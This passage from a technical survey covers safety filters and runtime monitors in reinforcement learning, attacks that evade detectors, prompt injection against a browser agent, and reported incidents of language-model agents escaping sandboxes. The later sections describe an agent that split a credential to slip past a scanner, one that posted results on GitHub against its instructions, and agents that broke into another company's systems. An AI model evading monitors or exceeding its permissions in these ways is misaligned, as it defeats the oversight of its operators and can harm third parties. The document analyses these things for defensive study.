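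The experiments compared these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. With a deterministic algorithm and no remedy, placing the filter in the environment gave clearly better results than placing it inside the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to learn. The remedies largely fixed this. With them, at least one version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

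With A2C, penalties greatly improved the return on the pendulum and the quadrotor but slightly lowered it on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. The main comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who must pick a weight in advance may do worse.

### When a filter costs no reward

A theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026), by Oh and others, gives a more favourable view of training with a filter. It applies to a perfect filter, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, explain. Such a filter keeps the system inside the invariant safe set whatever the policy proposes, and it leaves an action unchanged if that action would have kept the system there anyway. Under these conditions, for every state s in the invariant safe set,

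max V_F(s) over all policies = max V(s) over safe policies,

where V_F is the expected return with the filter on and V is the return without it. A filtered policy can do at least as well as the best safe policy, because the filter would leave that policy's actions alone. It cannot do better, because everything it does is safe.

The theorem is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' results because it concerns the return with the filter on. A cart policy that never brakes can be optimal under a perfect filter and still crash without it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the best policy, and action aliasing can make that policy harder to find.

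Many practical filters are more cautious than necessary. The barrier filter for the cart requires half braking at 10 m, although the cart could safely coast for another half second. Zhang and colleagues measured how such caution affects the return on a simple task, in which a body moving along a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre while the reward encourages it to move towards points at a distance of 2. The best possible controller had a return of −219.37. A policy trained through an exact filter reached −219.40, while one trained through a cautious filter based on a simplified model reached only −241.39.

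Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, FAITH, for machines whose exact filter nobody can calculate. It learns a safety critic, a fallback policy and a filter network that corrects the task policy's actions. The filter network learns to minimise

‖a − a_task‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where a_task is the proposed action, a is the corrected one, Q estimates the worst future harm, and δ is a safety margin. Positive values of Q predict a violation. A large λ makes safety more important than staying close to the proposal. If every action leads to a violation, the filter still has a goal, which is to approach the action with the least predicted harm. The task policy trains through this filter with PPO and receives only the task reward, with no penalty for corrections.

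Preventing accidents also makes it harder to train a monitor alongside the policy, because the monitor's critic then has fewer dangerous states to learn from. FAITH therefore keeps records of earlier unsafe steps and sometimes lets the fallback policy control the machine during training. The table shows the return and the share of safe episodes with and without two parts of the method, averaged over three training runs. In Car-Circle, a Safety Gym task, a simulated car has to stay within bounds while earning reward.

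| Training method | Body on a line | Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 / 100% | 19.2 / 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 / 97.5% | 9.0 / 98.4% |
| No records from the fallback policy | −221.6 / 83.9% | 18.2 / 97.7% |

On Car-Circle, training without the filter more than halved the return, because the policy had not adapted to the filter's corrections. Leaving out the fallback policy's records hardly changed the return on either task but made the system less safe. The drop in safety varied widely between the three runs on the simpler task.

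Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. With FAITH, the robot stayed out of these areas in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, compared with 80.37% for an ordinary walking policy, and earned 97% of that policy's return. When a push at the start of each episode threatened to knock the robot over, it stayed out in 85.45% of episodes, compared with 84.52% for the best competing filter. Its return was about a third lower than with that filter, because it often let itself fall away from the people. The safety rule covered only the reserved areas, so a fall did not count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues note that their learned filter does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results.

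### Safety to Competence

A filter may be more of a handicap against an opponent that can exploit its corrections. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested this with two simulated four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault.

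The Safety to Competence method first trains a robust barrier filter against an adversary, as described in the previous section. It then trains the task policies with the filter on, and keeps the same filter on after training. The reward is 1 for winning the race to the line and −1 for losing it, with extra reward for walking well in the early stages and no penalty for interventions. The policy plays some training games against earlier versions of itself, mainly ones it beats about half the time, to keep it from specialising against one opponent.

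Wu and colleagues measure how vulnerable a policy π is by its exploitability,

V* − min J(π, π′),

where V* is the result that perfect play guarantees, J is the policy's average result, and the minimum is over all opponents π′. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on in the filtered game is also one that neither can improve on in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The reasoning is the same as for a single agent. A better safe policy would pass through the filter unchanged, so the player could already have used it in the filtered game. The proof does not cover opponents who are willing to break the rules.

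The experiments compared Safety to Competence with four methods that train without a filter: ending an episode at the first violation, penalising violations, CPO, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty for a violation. Wu and colleagues tested the policies from these four methods without the filter and with it added after training. In the asymmetric version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out. The table shows the share of games won and the share without a safety violation, averaged over five training runs.

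| Training method | Symmetric | Symmetric, filter added | Asymmetric | Asymmetric, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5% / 90.0% | always on | 77.5% / 87.9% | always on |
| Early termination | 56.0% / 84.2% | 51.3% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 69.7% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8% / 75.9% | 53.5% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 68.9% | 41.6% / 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% / 65.3% | 40.5% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 71.4% |
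| Lagrangian | 37.2% / 69.1% | 44.6% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 67.6% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 points and changed the share of wins by at most 7.4 points. The filter did more harm in the asymmetric game, where three of the four methods won fewer games with it. The early-termination policy's wins fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting their play. FAITH's results without training through the filter support this explanation because they change only that part of the method, whereas the policies compared here also differ in how they learned about safety.

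Even with its filter on, Safety to Competence broke a safety rule in about one symmetric game in ten. Wu and colleagues did not test its policies with the filter off, and nothing in the training encourages safe behavior without it.

Wu and colleagues also estimated exploitability in the symmetric game, where V* is zero. Against Safety to Competence, the strongest opponent in the tournament had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate. For the other methods, this gap was between 54 and 75 points. The opponents included unfiltered policies, so the result does not depend on every policy playing safely. But none of them had been trained specifically to beat the finished policy, as the adversaries in Go had, so its true exploitability could be much higher than the estimated 0.11.

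In the hardware trials, a four-legged robot played the asymmetric game against a person, with ten trials for each method in each role. As the attacker, the robot trained with Safety to Competence reached the line in seven trials and broke no safety rule in eight. The early-termination policy, the best of the other methods, reached the line in five and stayed safe in six. As the defender, the robot trained with Safety to Competence kept the person from scoring until time ran out in seven trials and stayed safe in nine, compared with six and eight for early termination. CPO stayed safe in all ten defending trials but never stopped the person from scoring.

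Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, so the trials can't establish that Safety to Competence is better than early termination. The person reached a higher average peak speed against Safety to Competence, 2.14 m/s compared with 1.86 m/s when the robot attacked, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that the policy faced harder opposition. However, a violation ended the trial, so the person may have had less time to speed up against the other policies. The hardware trials also left out the versions with the filter added after training, so they can't separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with one.

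## Failures that get past both the policy and the monitor

When a monitor checks a policy's actions, a violation normally requires two failures. The policy has to propose an unsafe action, and the monitor has to let it through. For each action,

P(violation) = P(unsafe proposal) × P(monitor misses it, given the proposal).

A miss here includes cases where the monitor detects the danger but its fallback policy cannot prevent the violation. The formula excludes accidents the monitor causes, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking.

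Adversarial training lowers the probability of an unsafe proposal, and a better monitor lowers the probability of a miss. Measuring these two probabilities separately and multiplying them can give the wrong probability of an unsafe action getting past both if training changes which unsafe actions the policy proposes, because the monitor may be better at catching some than others.

### How training can raise the miss rate

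The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 0.9% of all actions are plainly unsafe, such as accelerating towards a nearby wall, and 0.1% are subtly unsafe, such as braking slightly too late on a wet floor. The monitor misses 1% of the plain cases and 50% of the subtle ones, so the probability of a violation is

0.9% × 0.01 + 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.059%.

The table compares two ways of training this policy further, with the monitor left unchanged.

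| Further training | Unsafe proposals | Monitor's miss rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 5.9% | 0.059% |
| Removes 90% of the plain cases | 0.19% | 27% | 0.051% |
| Removes half of the subtle cases | 0.95% | 3.6% | 0.034% |

Removing most of the plain cases cuts unsafe proposals by 81% but violations by only 14%. An engineer who assumed that the miss rate was still 5.9% would expect violations in 0.011% of actions, less than a quarter of the true figure. Halving the subtle cases hardly changes the number of unsafe proposals, but it cuts violations by 42%.

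*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) distinguishes a monitor's safety gain, the hazard it removes, from the residual hazard, the hazard that remains. In the example, removing the plain cases lowers the safety gain from 0.94 to 0.14 percentage points because the monitor has fewer easy cases to catch. The residual hazard also falls, from 0.059% to 0.051%, so the system is slightly safer even though the monitor contributes less.

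### A safer driving policy in a less safe car

The monitor's miss rate can rise so much that the whole system becomes less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) observed this in a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A deep reinforcement learning policy drove the car. A separate monitor, ordinary software that did not learn, tracked obstacles with lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and triggered emergency braking.

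They saved five versions of the policy at different stages of non-adversarial training and tested each on 2,400 trips through a simulated city. When a trip ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had trained for longer.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
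|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With the fifth version, the crash rate fell in all four conditions without the monitor but rose in all four with it. The average rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km, whereas a prediction that assumed an unchanged miss rate would have had it falling to 0.107.

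Terrosi and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to handle the situations where the monitor used to help, and that the remaining ones were harder for the monitor. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they do not report which kinds of crash remained. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. The car was still very unsafe, and all five versions came from one training run. With the monitor, the first version crashed more than any later one, so training did not make the car less safe at every stage.

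The monitor still helped every version of the policy. But after retraining a policy, engineers have to test it again with its monitor. This takes far more driving than testing the two separately, because crashes are rarer when both are working.

### Choosing an adversary that looks for misses

An adversary that earns a reward whenever the policy proposes an unsafe action will mostly find plain cases, because they are more common. The designer can find the subtle ones by switching the monitor on during adversarial training and rewarding the adversary only for violations that still occur. In the invented example, removing about a sixth of the subtle cases prevents as many violations as removing 90% of the plain ones.

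This adversary has less to learn from because the monitor stops about 94 of every 100 unsafe proposals, so only about six earn a reward. The designer could give the adversary a smaller reward for unsafe actions that the monitor only just rejects, and phase this out as the adversary improves.

Plain cases still matter because each one interrupts the machine. The monitor has to block about 0.92% of all actions after training that halves the subtle cases, but only 0.14% after training that removes most of the plain cases. If the monitor breaks down, the policy from the first kind of training will also take five times as many unsafe actions as the policy from the second. A designer with enough computing time should therefore train against both kinds of adversary.

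Penalising the policy for interventions has the opposite bias, because the penalty applies only to actions that the monitor catches and gives the policy no reason to avoid those it misses. The designer also needs a separate penalty for safety violations. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the monitor even less effective, but they do not test this.

### When the policy and monitor share a sensor

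At 4 m/s, the cart needs 8 m to stop. If its distance sensor reads 10 m when the wall is 7 m away, the policy coasts, and a monitor that relies on the same reading allows it. If the sensor continues to add 3 m, the monitor will start to brake only when the wall is 5 m away, and the cart will hit it at about 2.4 m/s.

Shared errors can make the policy and the monitor fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fails on one approach in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one approach in a million. If the same sensor error causes half of each one's failures, both fail on about one approach in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

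One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor. The cart's monitor could estimate the distance by counting wheel turns from a known starting point, then use the shorter of that estimate and the distance sensor's reading. This works even if the distance sensor is wrong by far more than expected, but it also causes a false stop whenever either distance is too short.

The second sensor must also fail for different reasons than the first. Fog can affect both a camera and a lidar, and researchers have designed objects that neither detects reliably. Even a separate sensor doesn't make all the failures independent. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' car had its own lidar but still became less effective as the policy improved.

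Another remedy is to add a margin for sensor error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m, the monitor should require braking at a reading of 11 m instead of 8 m. The cart then stops safely despite the error, but it stops 3 m short of the wall when the sensor is accurate.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adapts this margin to each observation. Its perception system uses conformal prediction to output a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. When the camera image is clear, the set can be small, and the shield restricts the agent less.

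The guarantee applies to each observation separately, so a 95% chance of including the true state does not mean a 95% chance of a safe run. Limiting the risk of each step has the same problem.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use earlier observations. They assume engineers know how the machine moves but must estimate from labelled examples how often its perception system makes each kind of mistake. Their shield calculates intervals for these error rates and tracks which states are consistent with all the observations so far. It permits only actions that meet a minimum probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps. The shield improved safety over existing methods in four case studies. Its guarantee requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, and an attacker who chooses the errors can push the rates outside.

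The designer can also train the policy to withstand false readings. If the cart's policy never exceeds 3.7 m/s at a reading of 10 m, the cart can still stop when the wall is only 7 m away. This protects the cart even when the monitor is wrong, but training does not guarantee this protection, and an error of 5 m would be too large for both this policy and a 3 m margin. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the earlier warning that false observations may leave no policy that is best in every state.

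### Detecting tampered observations

Engineers can instead add a monitor that checks the observations themselves. If the cart's sensor reads 7.4 m and the cart is moving at 4 m/s, the reading a tenth of a second later should be about 7.0 m, so a reading of 10 m must be wrong.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, applied this idea to camera images. A neural network predicts the current image x̂ from earlier images and actions. The detector then runs the policy on both the predicted image and the observed image x, and raises an alarm if

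Σ_a |π(a | x̂) − π(a | x)| > H,

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after receiving image x, and H is a threshold. Comparing action probabilities instead of pixels means that harmless errors in the prediction matter less. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted image, so it can continue its task instead of stopping.

In tests on five Atari games, with three kinds of attack each applied to half of the agent's steps, the detector generally did better than three detectors designed for single images. In separate tests, agents that acted on the predicted images kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the images.

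The method depends on its prediction network, and detection on Pong improved as that network became more accurate. Lin and colleagues trained the network on a million images per game and warn that the method would be hard to use in uncontrolled settings, where scenes vary more. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could tamper with earlier images too, so that the prediction would be wrong in the same way as the observation. They expected such an attack to be easier to detect because it would have to last longer, but they did not test this.

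The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, needs no earlier images. Let J(s) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action in image s. J is small when the policy strongly prefers one action. The detector changes the image by a small step η and calculates

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η].

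The bracketed part is what J would be after the step if it changed along a straight line, so L measures how sharply J curves. On ordinary images, L is usually negative. An attacker searches near the original image for one that makes the policy prefer a wrong action. The search tends to end where small steps bring little further gain. J can't curve strongly downward there, so L is higher on attacked images. The detector raises an alarm when L is unusually far from its average on unattacked runs.

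Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested a monitor for attacked images on seven Atari games and six kinds of attack, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary images. It detected between 69% and 100% of attacked images. They then designed attacks to both fool the policy and avoid detection, while keeping at least 90% of the original attack's effect on the policy. Against the most successful of these, the detection rate ranged from 38% on Seaquest to 85% on RoadRunner, compared with 72% and 99% on those games when the same kind of attack wasn't designed to avoid detection.

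Detecting 38% of attacked images may be enough if the attack must last for many images, but the detector is least useful against an attack that needs only one wrong action. If errors were independent, the detector would catch at least one of ten attacked images more than 99% of the time, though it would also raise a false alarm in about 10% of ten-image stretches without an attack. Errors on successive images are probably correlated, so the true chance of detection is lower.

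Adding more monitors helps if they miss different failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several kinds on a vision system for landing aircraft, including monitors for conditions outside the system's intended use and for inputs unlike its training data. Each kind caught different threats. But even individual monitors interrupted the system too often for safety-critical use, and combining them adds up their false alarms.

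### Attacks that look like a normal run

A detector that compares observations with what normally happens cannot catch an attack that imitates normal observations. In the cart example, the jump from 7.4 m to 10 m revealed the error. An attacker could instead increase the error by 4 cm at each reading. After 75 readings the sensor would be wrong by 3 m, but each reading would be 36 cm lower than the last instead of 40 cm, a difference that ordinary noise could hide.

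Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study how far an attacker can take this. Their attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

KL(P_normal ‖ P_attacked) ≤ k,

where P_normal and P_attacked are the probabilities of each possible sequence of observations and actions, without and with the attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are, and k limits how easy the attack is to detect. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. No detector that receives only the observations and actions can then do better than guessing, however much data it collects.

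A one-step example shows how an attacker can lower an agent's reward without being detected. A task starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that suits the state and 0 otherwise. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A in two thirds of runs instead of one third, which a detector would eventually notice. Suppose the attacker instead always lies in state A but lies only half the time in state B. The agent now observes A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of runs, the same as without an attack. Its average reward falls to 1/3, so the attacker does less harm than by always lying but stays hidden.

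In longer tasks, the attacker can feed the agent observations from a simulated run that responds realistically to the agent's actions. For example, the agent may be balancing a simulated pole perfectly while the real one falls.

The attack requires an attacker who controls the observations, knows how the environment responds to actions, and can study a policy that no longer changes. The agent must also have no other evidence of what is happening, such as a separate sensor or a reward signal at run time. An attacker who controls only one of two sensors, or has an inaccurate model of the machine, may fail to keep the false run consistent.

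Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. They trained a detector on unattacked runs and set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them. The table compares a conventional learned attack with an illusory attack, both with a perturbation budget of 0.2 on observations scaled by their largest value.

| Task | Return without attack | Conventional attack: return / detected | Illusory attack: return / detected |
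|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 / 96% | −261 / 1.6% |

The illusory attacks caused less harm than the conventional ones but still ruined the agent's performance on every task. The detector flagged them about as rarely as it flagged normal runs. With a budget of only 0.05, the illusory attack reduced CartPole's return to 13 and was detected in only 1.5% of runs. Perfect illusory attacks, which had no practical limit on how much they could change, were sometimes less harmful, and on Hopper they reduced the return only to 679.

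These results may not hold for other detectors. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the illusory attacks to the sensitivity of the detector they used. Its 0% detection rate on HalfCheetah is below its false alarm rate, which means it flagged attacked runs less often than normal ones, and another detector might be able to detect that difference. Only the perfect attack is theoretically guaranteed to be undetectable.

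Robust policies gave limited protection against the conventional learned attack. At the larger budget, the attack scored 87% on a scale where higher scores mean more harm. Training against a learned adversary reduced the score to 79%, and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to observations so that false changes have less influence, reduced it to 72%.

People did no better than the detector at spotting the illusory attacks. Ten graduate students watched short videos of two of the tasks and marked any that looked different from an unattacked example. They marked 34% of unattacked videos, 32% of those with illusory attacks and more than 80% of those with conventional attacks. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and a trained operator might notice more.

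A monitor that uses the same observations is no more likely than the policy to detect the attack. A shield would classify every action in the false run as safe, and an alarm for unfamiliar states would not sound because the false run looks familiar. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough and that engineers may also have to protect the sensors and the connections that carry their data. The cart's wheel counter would also help, as long as the attacker could not alter its readings too.

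### Tests that attack both at once

Few tests published in 2025 and 2026 seem to use false observations to attack a policy and its monitor together. The attack by Fan and colleagues targets policies. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own attack with four others, including two by Liu and colleagues, and none of those four is designed to avoid a monitor.

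Some recent work attacks the whole system physically. For example, Oh and colleagues pushed a simulated robot while its safety filter was on, but the filter still received accurate readings. The closest tests with false observations are older ones by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen and by Franzmeyer and colleagues. Both used detectors that only raise alarms and measured attacks by their effect on the agent's performance, not by safety violations.

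A fuller test would let one attacker control the readings that both the policy and a shield or safety filter receive, and reward the attacker only for real violations. Testers could run the test once with a shared sensor and once with a separate sensor for the monitor, keeping the attacker's budget the same. The difference in violations would show how much protection the separate sensor adds.

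## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents built on language models, neural networks that generate text. These agents use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Runtime monitors and adversarial training methods exist for these agents, but they work somewhat differently than they do for a cart or a drone.

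### Actions made of text

The user gives the agent a task in words. The model writes a command, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. During training, an automated grader scores the outcome, for example by running tests on the agent's code or having another model judge an answer, and this score is the reward.

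The policy still maps observations to actions, but there are too many possible actions to list. A model that writes a 100-token message, with 50,000 choices for each token, can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages. A shield can't store a risk for each one, and it can't calculate the risks either, because that would require a model of how every website, program and recipient might respond.

The safety rule is just as hard to write down. Whether an agent may forward a document depends on what the document contains, who will receive it and what the user wanted. Engineers can write exact rules for some actions. For example, they can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, which works like a shield for the actions it covers. For other actions, the monitor is usually another language model that reads the agent's text and actions. Such a monitor resembles a learned safety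 critic more than a shield, and its judgments are not proven to be correct.

### Training a browser agent against planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. This is an attack on observations, but the attacker can write anything in the part of the page they control, rather than being limited to a perturbation of at most ε. Smoothness is of little use as a defence, because the agent should follow an instruction from the user but not the same instruction from a stranger.

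OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training against such attacks. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. The adversary is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections. The process has four steps:

1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
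2. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still work.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for the attacker because a harmful task such as making a bank transfer takes many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. The attacker can also read the agent's full reasoning, an advantage that outsiders don't have. According to OpenAI, the attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers had missed.

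In one attack, the attacker sent the user an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and resigned on the user's behalf, without ever writing the reply.

OpenAI also uses these records to improve safeguards outside the model, including its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent with each task. When OpenAI sees a new technique in real attacks, it can add it to the same process.

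### What the training achieved

In December 2025, OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no figures on how much the update helped. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the injection attempt in OpenAI's demonstration and warned the user. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

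Stopping an attack that the developer already has is weak evidence that an agent will stop new ones. KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, then lost to the next one. The *GPT-Red* result is more encouraging, since varied attackers improved a language model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't measure Atlas's resistance. The attacks that users posted when Atlas launched don't measure the updated version either, because they came two months before the update. In one that Fortune (2025) describes, buttons on a web page contained hidden commands to copy text to the user's clipboard.

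OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely. It compares the problem to online scams and says the nature of the attack makes guarantees difficult. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

With invented numbers, suppose an injection succeeds in 2% of attempts and training reduces this to 0.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a probability of at least one success of

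1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% before training, and 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% after it.

With 1,000 emails, the probability after training rises to about 86%. An attacker now has to send ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. This may deter someone who has to tailor each email to its victim, but not someone who can send thousands automatically.

Restricting the agent limits the damage from a successful attack. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account. A logged-out agent can't send email from the user's account, whatever instructions a web page contains, so this restriction works even against attacks nobody has thought of. The agent also asks for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something, which helps only if the user reads the request carefully. According to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises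 organisations to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection, because they may never be able to prevent it entirely.

### From single actions to whole sessions

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

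In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour and submitted its results. As in a prompt injection, the agent followed text it came across while working over its operator's instructions, although here nobody had planted the text.

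In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner detected a login credential in the command and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the full credential never reached the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

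A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss such behaviour because whether an action is harmful depends on what came before. An agent's job may include opening a confidential file and sending messages, but sending the contents of that file to a stranger is a leak. A shield can track this history, but only for a formal rule. Without such a rule, the monitor has to read the whole session and judge what the agent's actions are leading to.

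OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training that targeted this weakness produced a model that followed its instructions for longer.

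To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. The same incidents had guided the design of the safeguards, so the test is like testing a policy against the adversary it trained with. The replays were also imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

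The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran. A rating based on what the command would have done could have been higher.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

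### Monitors in layers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

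OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the system as it stood in October. Cheap checks cover a lot of activity, and more expensive ones examine whatever looks suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how the main layers work:

- Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers inside the agent's network rather than its text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms, and also sends on a random 5% of the activity they pass.
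- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning, messages and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier transcripts and run code in isolation to examine the evidence.

The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

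Layered monitoring can reduce the false alarms that outnumber true ones when violations are rare. The monitor in the earlier example raised 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. If a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain. Most alarms are then true, but the system catches 86% of the dangerous steps instead of 95%. The random sample partly offsets such losses because the reviewer may find violations in it that the probes missed. A reviewer built on a model similar to the agent may still make the same errors as the agent, as a policy and a monitor do when they use the same sensor.

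Unlike a shield, this system often evaluates an action only after the agent has taken it. The reviewer checks the training runs and Codex sessions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Whether this is soon enough depends on how quickly the agent could do harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The same alert would be too late for a command that deletes a database in a second, which can only be prevented by a restriction that blocks the command in advance.

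The replay is another test on a known incident. A case from September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. But this is one case, known because the monitor caught it, so it doesn't show how many similar cases the monitor missed.

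A monitor also can't catch misbehaviour in sessions it doesn't cover. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If misbehaviour were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that caught 95% of the misbehaviour in the sessions it covered would catch between 71% and 89% of the total. METR also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes.

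### Alignment training, containment and monitoring together

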